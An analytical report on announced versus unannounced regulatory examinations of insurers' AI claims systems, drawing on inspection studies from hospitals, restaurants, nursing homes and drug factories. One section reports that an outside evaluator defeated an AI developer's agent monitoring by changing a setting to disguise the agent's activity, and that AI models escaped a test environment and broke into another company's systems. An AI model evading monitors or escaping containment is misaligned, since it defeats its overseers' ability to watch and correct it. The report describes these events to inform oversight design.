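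Another dispute was over repeated requests. Gyger and colleagues wanted regulators to accept any answers a company had given another state within the past 12 months, unless the regulators had a specific reason not to. Under version 5.0, regulators may accept earlier answers that are still current. This rule is more sensible for software that a supplier may update every month.

The ACLI asked for the pilot to be voluntary and without penalties, and for regulators not to use its findings unfairly against participants in later examinations. The pilot plan left states free to take other regulatory action on AI. In *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, Hilton (2025) reports that Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, emphasized that regulators don't have to use the questionnaire and described it as a way "to better understand what it is that companies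 are doing". But Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, written by lawyers advising insurers, describes a pilot request as partly "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what examiners look at later. If insurers follow this advice, their lawyers will polish the answers, which would make the supporting documents even more important.

Commenters also wanted regulators to focus on harmful outcomes and make sure that people could easily get decisions corrected, according to NAIC's summary of the feedback. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative, raised the problem of "sources of truth" in automated prior authorization, presumably meaning which records a system should rely on when they conflict. NAIC staff also adopted wording from Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program. Version 5.0 requires companies to describe how they track complaints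 about AI and resolve errors, but it has no question about how many customers appealed or how often they won.

Commenters also proposed that regulators require tests of the whole automated process as well as the model. This would matter if, for example, the hypothetical insurer's model were sound but the software that reads scanned estimates misplaced the decimal point. The regulators now ask about AI systems as well as models, but they state that their questions about a company's program create no new requirements. An insurer that has never tested its whole process can say so, and regulators might not object.

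### When the supplier has the answers

An insurer that licenses its system from a supplier may not have the model, its training data or its test results. One property insurer told the regulators, through its trade association, that it might be unable to complete Exhibit D for such a system. The supplier might lack this information too. Many companies build products on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by someone else, and commenters pointed out that these often come with no record of where the training data originated.

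A blank answer suggests that the insurer can't check for itself whether the system makes mistakes, though it doesn't show that the system makes them. The examiner can then ask what the insurer relied on when it decided that the system was good enough to judge claims. If it relied only on the supplier's sales material, she has found a weakness in the insurer's controls without seeing the model.

Insurers can avoid some of this trouble through their contracts. The Model Bulletin encourages them to seek, where available, the right to audit a supplier or receive audit reports, and a promise that the supplier will cooperate with regulators. The hypothetical insurer would also need notice of every update and permission to run its own tests. It would want the supplier to keep old versions, since replay is impossible without them. Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be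 much harder to obtain than controls within the insurer's power. A small insurer probably can't dictate terms to a supplier with hundreds of customers. The contract is one of the most useful documents for an examiner to read early, because it shows what information the insurer is entitled to demand.

Audit rights don't help unless someone uses them, so an examiner should ask when the insurer last audited the supplier, what the audit tested and what changed as a result. An audit of the supplier's data security, for example, could be thorough without testing whether the model decides claims correctly.

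Regulators have considered going to suppliers directly. A separate NAIC working group began to draft a framework for companies that supply data and models to insurers, and its main goal was access to those data and models, according to NOLHGA (2025), an organization of the state associations that protect customers of failed life and health insurers. The working group published a draft for comment in December 2025. The ACLI opposed it. Its letter to the working group, *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (Gyger and Bayerle, 2026), called a compulsory framework unnecessary because the Model Bulletin already gives guidance on suppliers. But that guidance is addressed to insurers. If a supplier refuses to let an insurer test its model, the bulletin gives the insurer a reason not to use that supplier, but the regulator gains no new power over the supplier.

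Direct access would also be more efficient when many insurers use the same product. Imsirovic warned that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a supplier, while a single weakness could affect many insurers at once. If ten insurers with a similar mix of claims rent the system that wrongly denies 600 claims a year, one fault would cause 6,000 wrong denials a year. Finding it through ten separate examinations would be wasteful. Companies name their suppliers in Exhibits C and D, so a department could already compile these names and see which recur. Sharing that list with other states would be harder, since each has its own confidentiality law.

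In November 2026, California's insurance department began surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI, including the role of suppliers (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Answers are due on December 30. A public workshop on December 15 will cover insurers' responsibility for suppliers' technology, among other topics. The department will use the results to decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance.

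### True answers from a company that doesn't know

Suppose the hypothetical insurer holds its own model, answers every question honestly and attaches every document. It rates the claims system high-risk and reports 98.8 percent accuracy in a test of the current version. Each month a supervisor reviews 20 randomly chosen decisions and corrects any mistakes. In a year she reads 240 of the 50,000 decisions, including about three of the wrong denials, and probably treats each as an isolated error. The complaints department logs six letters and answers them all.

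An examiner could confirm that the company has a written program, a recent test, human review and a working complaints process. The company still wrongly denies 60 percent of the claims in one class, and it can't disclose this fault because nobody there has noticed it.

Since states can add their own questions, a regulator could ask the company for its denial rate in each class of claim, before and after the latest update. To answer, an employee would have to count the decisions rather than quote the company's policies, and she would find a class in which the system denied 70 percent of claims.

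## Deciding whether to give notice

A company that hasn't noticed a fault in its AI system can't hide it, however much warning it gets. Warning matters more when managers know about a problem or routinely tidy up before examinations. American insurance regulators usually accept this risk and announce their examinations, and state law often leaves them little choice.

### The 60-day rule and its exceptions

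Under NAIC's 2017 handbook, a department can skip the usual 60 days' notice if it has reason to believe that a warning might lead to important records being destroyed, or if the delay would harm policyholders or claimants. The rule still seems to apply, because NAIC's *2025 Release of the Market Regulation Handbook* (2025) lists all the revisions in that year's edition and none concerns notice. But it may change, since the regulators' 2026 modernization working group is reviewing the handbook and examination methods, according to NAIC minutes.

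The notice letter states the date, scope and purpose of the examination and the period under review. It also requests lists that take time to produce, such as every claim in that period. An insurer whose letter mentions denied claims knows which AI system the examiners will look at.

NCOIL's template statute, which the organization readopted in November 2025, is stricter. The department must announce an examination at least 60 days before the estimated start, with no exception for records that might disappear. Another section allows immediate action in extraordinary circumstances that put consumers at risk. A department could argue that this covers examinations, but the company's lawyers could reply that the notice rule requires an announcement "in no case later than 60 days" before the start. The insurer will often have even earlier warning, because the department must discuss its market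 analysis with the company before taking further action.

Several states write an exception into the notice rule itself. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Market conduct examinations* waives the 60 days' notice in extraordinary circumstances that indicate a risk to consumers. The Revised Code of Washington's *Market conduct examinations* has a similar exception, and Texas also exempts extraordinary circumstances, according to FindLaw. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Notice of Examination* is stricter. The director must first determine that the company has broken or is breaking the law, and that waiting would continue to injure consumers. The company can then have an expedited hearing. Missouri's exception is little help to a department that only suspects a violation and wants to examine the company to find out.

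Minnesota comes closest to banning unannounced examinations. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Scheduling Conference and Order*, examiners may not appear unannounced at an insurer's place of business unless it is necessary to preserve evidence.

The hypothetical insurer's system would wrongly deny about 99 more claims during 60 days' notice, but that harm is a weak reason to skip notice. A department could cite those denials only if it already knew about the fault, and in that case it could protect claimants faster by writing to the company that day and telling it to stop.

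### Unannounced inspections in the European Union

In the EU, by contrast, Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the general law on checking products already on the market, requires member states to give their authorities certain minimum powers, including unannounced on-site inspections, entry to business premises and buying samples under a false identity. An authority has to act proportionately, but it doesn't have to show that records are at risk.

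The AI Act applies this law to AI systems. Its Article 74 lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections remotely, which suits software better than an office visit because the system may run on a supplier's servers elsewhere. Authorities can also access a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient, so an inspector can't demand it at the start of an inspection. When a company tests a high-risk system under real conditions before selling it, Article 60 provides for unannounced inspections of the trial, and Article 76 lets the authority suspend or end the trial.

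For now, an inspector who arrives unannounced can look for practices that the Act bans outright but has few high-risk duties to enforce. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in already regulated products to August 2, 2028. Even after those dates, the duties would probably not apply to the hypothetical insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not ordinary claims decisions.

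### What a company can change in 60 days

Suppose the insurer gets its letter on March 1 and the examiners arrive on April 30. The managers have read the six complaints, suspect something is wrong and want a clean report. Their system scores every claim and denies any whose score passes a threshold.

| | What managers could do after the letter | Where the original would still appear |
|---|---|---|
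| Denial threshold | Raise it so that the system denies fewer claims, then lower it in June | The log of settings, and denial rates by week |
| Model version | Return to an older version or install a new one | The supplier's update records |
| Human review | Give the job to more people until the examiners leave | Staff rosters, and the time between approvals |
| Written procedures | Write the missing ones and improve the embarrassing ones | Copies that employees or other regulators already hold |
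| Letters already sent | Nothing | The claimants' copies |
| Payments already made | Nothing | Bank records |

The last two rows are the safest for an examiner to rely on. NAIC has examiners compare the department's own list of complaints with the company's register, so an insurer that deleted the six complaints would be easy to catch. Examiners also check that the dates in the company's computer match the dates its letters went out. If managers changed denials to payments in the database, the claimants' letters and the bank records would contradict them. The managers could actually pay the 600 people, which would be a good result, but the department should still find out why they needed to.

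Outside records can confirm what the company decided, but usually not how. A claimant's letter contains the outcome and perhaps a reason. The score, the model version and any change an employee made may be recorded only in the company's systems or its supplier's. If someone altered those fields, the file could still match every outside record but be wrong about why the claim failed.

Changes to the running system are easier to make but tend to leave evidence. The unusual class has about 83 claims a month, and the faulty system denies 58 of them. If managers sent the whole class to experienced staff from March 5, denials would fall to about eight a month. An examiner with a dated list of decisions would see the drop and could ask what happened in the first week of March. She would miss it if the examination covered only the previous calendar year, so the period under review should run up to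 the day she arrives.

Daily practice leaves the fewest records. The insurer's one reviewer has about two minutes for each claim. If four colleagues join her for the spring, they will have over ten minutes per claim, and time stamps would show the change. But no log records whether a reviewer reads the claimant's evidence before clicking "approve", or whether her supervisor complains when she overrules the system. An examiner could learn this by sitting beside her on an ordinary day, without notice. On April 30, after the insurer has had two months to prepare, the examiner would mostly learn how the staff behave when they expect an examination.

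An unannounced examination should help most when examiners want to see how the system and its staff work now, and least when they are reviewing past decisions whose records they can check against someone else's. Researchers have run trials in other fields to measure how much more inspectors find when they arrive unannounced.

Notice can also help, because the company may use the time to look for its own mistakes, but the department may not hear about them. Under NCOIL's model, regulators can't force an insurer to disclose documents from a voluntary compliance audit. The hypothetical insurer could discover the 600 denials in March, write a frank internal report and keep it from the examiners in May. The examiners would still have the claim files but would have to find the pattern themselves.

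### Preservation orders

A department can protect many records without a surprise examination by ordering the company to preserve them. A preservation order takes effect when it arrives and overrides the company's normal schedule for deleting old data. The company still gets its 60 days to prepare, but it may not alter or discard any of the specified records it already has.

Routine deletion alone justifies such an order. Suppose the insurer's supplier keeps detailed logs for only 30 days. When the letter arrives on March 1, the logs for February still exist. By April 30, the supplier has deleted every log from before the letter, and nobody has done anything improper. NAIC's exception for endangered records may not apply, since the deletion would have happened with or without a warning.

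For an AI decision system, the order should name the decision records, every model version in use during the period, the settings and written instructions, any monitoring warnings, and earlier drafts of the procedures. The department could also require a cryptographic hash of each file within a day or two. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. When the examiners receive the file in May, they calculate the hash again and compare it with the first. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since March, although it can't show whether someone falsified the file before then.

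Under NCOIL's model law, an insurer must make the details of a supplier's model available when examiners ask, and NCOIL suggests phasing this in over 12 to 18 months so that insurers can renegotiate their contracts. But a supplier can only hand over what it has kept, so if it replaces the model every month and deletes the old version, an order in March can't recover the version that denied a claim last July. The model law also excuses companies from producing electronic records that they identify as not reasonably accessible because of burden or cost, and an insurer might try that argument for an archived model.

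A preservation order also won't protect the logs if the company is willing to break it. If a department has grounds to fear this, examiners could arrive unannounced, copy the logs that day and leave the rest of the examination for later. Ideally, they would also copy the supplier's logs that day to check that the two sets agree. In Minnesota, the company might object that the visit wasn't necessary to preserve evidence because an order would have been enough. The department would then need some reason to think this company wouldn't comply.

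A preservation order applies only to records, so an examiner has to visit in person to check staffing, such as the reviewer and her four temporary colleagues.

### The costs of arriving unannounced

The company spends much of the 60 days on ordinary preparation. It finds the examiners somewhere to work, helps install their audit software and extracts the lists they asked for. Minnesota Statutes give an insurer at least 30 days to answer a request for information, and the insurer can extend that by up to 30 days simply by giving notice.

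Examiners who arrive unannounced may have no list of decisions, and without one they can't draw a proper random sample. They can watch staff, look at screens and copy whatever records are ready. An insurer with well-organized logs might export the list by the afternoon, but one that depends on a supplier might need weeks, and it may have to pay for the examiners' time in the meantime.

The people examiners need to talk to may also be absent. The employee who chose the denial threshold could be on vacation, and the engineers who built the model probably work for the supplier. If the reviewers work from home, examiners who make a surprise visit to headquarters won't find them there.

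Claimants also bear some of the burden. The hypothetical insurer decides about 200 claims each working day, so a visit that stopped work for two days would delay about 400 people, most of whom have no connection with the fault. This is a good reason to keep unannounced visits short and use them only for what surprise alone can reveal. Examiners could capture most of that in a day by watching reviewers and copying settings. The file review can follow with normal notice, and the company will lose little by having its data ready.

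### Outside evaluators inside AI developers

The companies that train the most advanced AI models now face a similar choice about when to let outsiders in. Outside evaluators have done most of their testing before release, through an external connection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses an alternative in which independent evaluators work inside the developer, with roughly the access of an employee doing similar work.

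In March 2026, one staff member from METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitoring ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

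The other assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, investigated the agents' behavior. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about earlier drafts of their report. They also asked for a fuller set of transcripts because the first was limited. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

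Both companies knew about the evaluations in advance, and the evaluators still found things the companies hadn't known. Anthropic couldn't have used a warning to hide a flaw it was unaware of. The March assessment is therefore good evidence for the value of deep access, but it isn't evidence either way about whether an unannounced visit would have found more. It also involved a single evaluator and covered only part of one company's monitoring.

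Charnock and colleagues consider four ways to time such visits. The developer and the evaluator agree on each ad hoc assessment separately. This is easy to arrange, but a developer may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Periodic assessments remove that choice and allow comparisons over time, but a developer that knows the schedule can select documents and coach its staff. Event-based assessments follow a trigger such as a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities. They bring in evaluators where the risk has changed, but only if the developer reports the trigger, which outsiders often can't see.

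The remaining option is an unannounced spot check at a random time within an agreed period. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give a more accurate picture of normal operations and encourage good habits between visits. They also expect practical problems, since evaluators need vetting, managed devices and supervision, and a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run. Developers might refuse such visits while the arrangement is voluntary. Spot checks would add little where the developer couldn't easily manipulate the evidence beforehand, and an insurer couldn't easily manipulate its old denial letters either.

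Charnock and colleagues prefer to give evaluators continuous access. Developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that any finding soon goes out of date. A permanent team could follow the changes, check that fixes still work and investigate an incident without negotiating access first. It also wouldn't have to set up each visit from scratch. Where continuous access isn't feasible yet, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic assessments of flexible length, with extra ones after important events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting a team with ongoing access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised evaluators access like an employee's.

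A permanent team of on-site evaluators has no arrival date to keep secret, but employees may still censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Evaluators who spend years in the same office may also grow too close to the company's staff, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review their findings.

Some researchers would reserve short-notice inspections for the most demanding cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance. The highest should hold even if a well-funded developer is actively trying to cheat, and its purpose might be to verify an agreement between the United States and China. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this level includes short-notice visits, hardware checks and continuous monitoring, and Brundage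 and colleagues consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection, including surprise inspection of data centers, as possible today, so the visits are probably not the obstacle.

Insurance departments can't station examiners permanently at most insurers. Federal regulators station at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant and keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, but a state department may have over 1,000 insurers to watch. An examination after each major model update would be more realistic. The department would need to hear about updates from the supplier as well as the insurer, because an insurer that wanted to avoid a visit could choose not to report an update.

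## Whether surprise visits find more violations

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing announced and unannounced examinations of insurers or of AI decision systems. The evidence comes from hospitals, restaurants, nursing homes and drug factories, and the results differ. Inspectors of Danish hospitals found about as many failures with notice as without, but restaurants in Las Vegas did clearly worse on surprise inspections than when they had an hour or so to prepare. The most likely explanation is that the restaurants had more to lose from a bad inspection, and that some kitchen faults take only minutes to fix.

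### The Danish hospital trial

In Denmark, a national institute checked every public hospital against quality standards and announced its visits beforehand. Doctors complained that the preparation took time away from patients, so the institute paid for a trial of unannounced visits. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals and randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones.

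The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers, which implied that the inspectors would come on the two days before it. The inspectors came on those days to the 11 hospitals in the announced group, but about three months earlier to the other 12. They worked in pairs of a doctor and a nurse and rated several wards on 113 indicators of good practice, producing 16,202 usable ratings.

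Inspectors recorded a failure, meaning anything short of consistent good practice, in 4.0 percent of ratings at the hospitals they visited unannounced and 3.5 percent at the others. After adjustment for the mix of indicators, the failure rate was 0.6 percentage points higher on unannounced visits, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval: 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher).

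But notice can only hide problems if hospitals use it to prepare, and the hospitals in this trial had little reason to. The institute had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers in the announced group may not have prepared, although the researchers couldn't confirm rumors of this. *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys*, the trial's protocol (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), adds that managers might not have believed the date, or might have welcomed a harmless chance to see how their staff coped without preparation. In any of these cases, the trial would have compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

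### How much the Danish result rules out

The 16,202 ratings were also less informative than they look. Ratings from one hospital tend to resemble each other, so 700 ratings from a single hospital are worth much less than one rating from each of 700 hospitals. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per hospital, which averaged 704. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the ratings within a hospital are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than ratings from different hospitals, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.01 when they planned the trial, but observed 0.11.

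| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a hospital (ρ) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Design effect | 8.0 | 78.3 |
| Effective sample size | 2,018 | 207 |
| Chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5 to 10 percent | 98% | about 27% |

The trial therefore provided about as much information as 207 independent ratings, or nine per hospital. The last row uses the increase that the researchers had expected surprise visits to produce. They planned for a 98 percent chance of detecting that increase, but with a correlation of 0.11 the trial would have missed it about three times in four.

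The published confidence interval still excludes that rise, since its upper limit is 2.5 percentage points, but it includes smaller increases that would matter to a regulator. If the failure rate were 3.5 percent, an increase of 2.5 points would mean about 70 percent more failures.

Even the 2.5 points may be too optimistic. An effective sample of 207 would give an interval of about five points either side of the estimate, but the published interval extends only 1.9 points. The researchers calculated it by resampling the 23 hospitals, which also allows for the correlation, but 22 of their 100 resamples failed to give an estimate. They may have measured the 0.11 on a different scale, which would explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the trial can't rule out even a rise of five points.

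### Restaurants with an hour's warning

In Las Vegas, a health inspector often checks several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall on one trip. The first inspection is a surprise, but the other restaurants can find out that an inspector is in the building, and they have about 84 minutes on average before their turn. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses data on 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare the same restaurant's inspections on days when it came first and days when it came later.

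When a restaurant was inspected first, inspectors gave it 21 percent more demerits, the penalty points that determine its grade, and found 31 percent more critical violations, the kind most directly related to foodborne illness. The increase was much larger for faults that staff could fix quickly. Lapses in procedure, such as not washing hands, were 26 percent more common. Faults that nobody could fix that day, such as bad plumbing or pests, were only about 5 percent more common, a difference close to zero.

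The study wasn't randomized, and inspectors chose the order of their visits, but this pattern makes the result more convincing. If inspectors had tended to start with restaurants they expected to be bad, or had become careless as the day went on, they would presumably have found more plumbing faults at the first restaurant too. Makofske also got similar results after allowing for each restaurant's previous score, and after leaving out later restaurants that the inspector reached more than an hour into the shift.

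Las Vegas restaurants have good reason to use their 84 minutes, because they must display their latest grade where customers can see it as they enter, and they must close if they receive more than 40 demerits. The Danish hospitals faced no comparable consequences during the trial. The Danish researchers could also easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Las Vegas, because a 31 percent increase in the hospitals' 3.5 percent failure rate would be 1.1 percentage points, well inside the published interval.

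### Smaller studies in health care and childcare

Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, searched for earlier research and found only three relevant articles. They then had inspectors visit Dutch nursing homes unannounced and return later with notice. The surprise visits didn't reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents received. Announced visits were better for assessing how the home was organized.

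The order of the visits could have distorted this comparison in either direction. A home might have fixed its problems after the first visit, which would make the surprise visit look more productive. But returning inspectors would know where to look, which would favor the announced visit.

*Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian pilot in which 20 health care organizations and seven general practices received two days' notice of an inspection, instead of the usual four months for organizations and a year for practices. More of them failed than at their previous, announced inspection, mostly because they did worse on clinical standards. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.044, according to Simonsen and colleagues). But the participants weren't randomly assigned, their performance may have changed since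 the previous inspection, and the short-notice inspections covered only some of the usual standards. Hinchcliff and colleagues rightly consider the pilot weaker evidence than the Danish trial.

They also describe a 1996 American study that may be more useful to a regulator deciding where to send examiners. Inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of childcare centers and compared the results with announced inspections from the previous six months. Centers that had done well in the announced inspections did about as well in the unannounced ones, but those that had done badly did even worse. If insurers behave similarly, an average across all insurers would understate how much a surprise visit reveals about the bad ones.

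### Drug factories

The largest planned comparison covers foreign factories that make drugs for the American market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually given these factories notice of inspections. *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended a properly designed pilot to find out what unannounced inspections would add. The FDA started one in India in March 2022 and later extended it to China. It plans about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours' notice or less. It calls all the inspections in the second group unannounced.

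GAO reported that by May 2024 the FDA had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced, and that officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years. The agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, Pharma Manufacturing reported. In May 2025, the FDA nonetheless announced plans to expand unannounced inspections abroad.

Even the finished pilot may not show whether surprise visits find more violations. In 2019, 13 percent of all FDA drug inspections found problems serious enough to justify regulatory action. If surprise raised that to 17 percent, an increase about as large as the one for critical violations in Las Vegas, a comparison of 250 announced and 250 unannounced inspections would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The agency could detect a difference more reliably by counting individual violations. For safety, it also sends two investigators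 on each unannounced visit, while most inspections used to have one. Unless announced visits in the pilot also get two, nobody will know whether surprise or the second investigator caused any difference in the results.

Inspectors vary a great deal in how many problems they find. New India Abroad reports a congressional analysis in which two FDA inspectors found no problems in a combined 24 inspections in India. Comparing announced and surprise visits would mean little if inspectors like these made most of the announced ones. The Danish researchers avoided this problem by assigning inspectors to hospitals at random.

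Other claims about drug factories are weaker still. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Protecting American Health Security* (2024), a congressional staff memo, says an earlier pilot in India in 2014 and 2015 exposed widespread misconduct, but it doesn't compare the results with those of announced visits. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reports that foreign factories had more than twice as many serious deficiencies as American ones, even though the foreign factories got notice. That comparison is between countries, so it can't show what factories hide when they get notice.

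### What announced visits can teach

Inspectors also visit to improve the places they inspect, and a visit that finds few violations might still prevent many. Two American studies of restaurants suggest that announced visits can have this effect.

In 2010, the health department in Utah's Salt Lake Valley randomly assigned 63 restaurants to announced inspections and kept 59 on unannounced ones, inspecting each restaurant four times. NEHA's *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011) reports significant reductions in two of the five kinds of violation the department tracked, poor personal hygiene and dirty equipment. Staff can fix both for a day, so the improvement could reflect only preparation for the visit unless it also showed up on unannounced visits. The department seems not to have adopted announced inspections permanently, since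 the Salt Lake County Health Department's *Inspection Reports* page now describes its inspections as unscheduled.

Minneapolis provides clearer evidence, because inspectors there made unannounced visits before and after the announced ones. Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, analyzed 1,314 inspections from 2001 to 2003. The announced visits began with a long interview in which the inspector and the manager discussed the risks in that particular kitchen. The table shows the share of inspections that found each violation at restaurants in the program:

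| Violation | Unannounced visit, before | Announced visit | Unannounced visit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty premises | 51% | 12% | 40% |
| Manager doesn't know how to prevent foodborne disease | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| Food exposed to cross-contamination | 20% | 14% | 9% |

Restaurants apparently cleaned up for the announced visit and then let most of the dirt return. The remaining improvement, from 51 to 40 percent, probably wasn't due to the visit, since premises also became cleaner at restaurants that never had an announced visit. Advance notice didn't help managers who lacked knowledge, but fewer managers lacked it by the next visit. Cross-contamination kept falling even when the inspector came unannounced. Neither violation fell significantly at restaurants outside the program.

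The announced visits found dirty premises at 12 percent of these restaurants, but the true figure on an ordinary day was three or four times as high. Even so, managers seem to have learned something lasting from the announced visits.

Managers probably learned from the interview, as Reske and colleagues suggest. Advance notice helped mainly by ensuring that the manager was there and had time to talk. An inspector could hold the same interview a week after a surprise visit and discuss results that the manager had no chance to prepare for.

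The study has weaknesses. Inspectors had some choice over which restaurants to visit, and those in the program started with more violations of several kinds, so some would probably have improved anyway. Complaints also rose instead of falling after the announced visit, from 25.8 to 39.1 per 1,000 restaurant-months, and reports of foodborne illness rose from 14.6 to 24.9. Reske and colleagues suggest that inspectors had encouraged managers to report illness, and that large restaurants attract more complaints. Size may explain why restaurants in the program had more complaints than others, but it doesn't explain the rise well.

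### Costs

Companies may save money when regulators stop giving notice, because they can't spend months preparing. Klerks and colleagues found some evidence that unannounced inspections reduced the burden on nursing homes. Inspectors in the Danish trial reported no shortage of time, data or staff, although they checked only a shortened set of the national standards. But according to Hinchcliff and colleagues, neither the Danish nor the Australian researchers quantified the savings. Denmark also kept its announced visits. Organizations facing their first unannounced inspection may put a lot of effort into training staff to be ready at any time. Researchers have studied whether nursing homes then behave better between visits.

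Unannounced visits may raise the regulator's own costs. Besides sending a second investigator, the FDA made two early unannounced visits in India that were wasted because one factory had gone out of business and another wasn't ready for inspection. It sent the investigators to other factories the next day. A wasted trip would be a bigger problem for a department with only one AI specialist.

### What carries over to AI decision systems

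An examination of an insurer can end in a fine and a public report, so insurers are more like Las Vegas restaurants than the hospitals in the Danish trial. Regulators therefore shouldn't conclude from the Danish result that advance notice is harmless.

The distinction between quick and slow fixes also applies to AI systems, although software changes which faults are quick to fix. It takes a manager a minute to change the threshold at which a system denies claims, which is faster than cleaning a kitchen. Given 60 days, the insurer could replace the whole model, just as a restaurant could replace its plumbing. The effect of 84 minutes' warning in Las Vegas may therefore understate how much 60 days' notice would change a running system. But restaurant inspectors depend more on surprise than examiners who read old denial letters, because there is no record of whether cooks washed their hands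 last month.

The employees who review the system's decisions are probably the closest match to kitchen staff. Suppose they skip the claimant's evidence in 7 percent of cases when they expect examiners and in 9.2 percent when they don't, again an increase of 31 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, examiners would have to watch about 2,400 independent decisions with notice and 2,400 without. But decisions at the same company are correlated. If the correlation were 0.11, as in the Danish hospitals, and examiners watched 100 decisions at each company, the design effect would multiply the required sample by about 12, to roughly 285 companies in each group. A single department could never visit that many, so many states would have to pool their results to establish whether surprise visits find more violations.

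The correlation could be far higher for the software's own decisions, because a single fault caused all 600 of the hypothetical insurer's wrong denials. A trial of surprise visits to companies with AI systems would need to include many different systems, even if each company could supply many files.

Insurers that rent the same system are like restaurants in one mall. Once examiners visit one, the supplier may warn the others, which may then have weeks to prepare. In Las Vegas, the health district occasionally sent several inspectors to a large building to inspect different restaurants at the same time, and Makofske recommends this as an inexpensive way to preserve surprise. Insurance departments could coordinate their visits in the same way, or copy the supplier's logs before approaching any of its customers.

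The lesson from Minneapolis applies to the insurer's staff but not to its model. An examiner can explain a problem to a manager, but someone still has to change the software, and that may require the supplier. If the meeting is announced, the claims manager and the supplier's engineers can both attend, and the examiner could show the insurer how to calculate its denial rate for each class of claim. If the insurer doesn't know about its 600 wrong denials, that meeting could help claimants more than a surprise visit would.

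## Whether unpredictable timing changes conduct between visits

Inspectors spend only a few days at any one company, so most of the good they do has to come from how companies behave the rest of the time. The Danish hospital trial couldn't measure this because it compared what inspectors found on single visits. Studying that behavior requires records that a company produces every day, whether or not anyone is inspecting it. American nursing homes keep such records, and economists have used them to test whether homes take better care of patients when an inspection is likely.

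### How an unannounced visit becomes predictable

A company that doesn't know the date of its next inspection may still have a good idea of when to expect it. The inspection hazard is the chance that an inspection comes in the next period, such as a week, given the time since the last one. If a regulator visits in the same week every year, the hazard is zero for 51 weeks and then 100 percent. If the regulator draws companies by lot each week, the hazard stays constant, so the time since its last inspection doesn't help a company predict the next one.

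Federal law requires states to inspect nursing homes without warning at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74 percent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For a home still awaiting its next inspection, the chance of one is close to zero in the first months and climbs steeply from about week 35. They also examined eight other American inspection programs, including those for New York City restaurants, mines, public housing and drug factories, and in every one the time since the last inspection helped to predict the next.

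Market conduct examinations may well follow a similar pattern, since the time since the last visit is one of the NAIC's listed reasons for an examination. But a department that must give 60 days' notice can still make its timing unpredictable by sending the notice letters at random times. Although the company would still have two months to prepare its running system, the examiners would read decisions made before the letter, when the company had no particular reason to be careful.

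### The cycle of effort in nursing homes

Nursing homes report every care worker's daily shifts from payroll records and regularly assess each patient. Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures from these data into an index of effort. Seven concern staffing, such as nursing hours per patient and weekend hours. The other two are the share of patients the home does not physically restrain and the share it does not give antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to keep patients quiet. They then compared each home with itself at different points between inspections. The staffing data covered 2017 to 2019, and the data on deaths covered 2013 to 2019.

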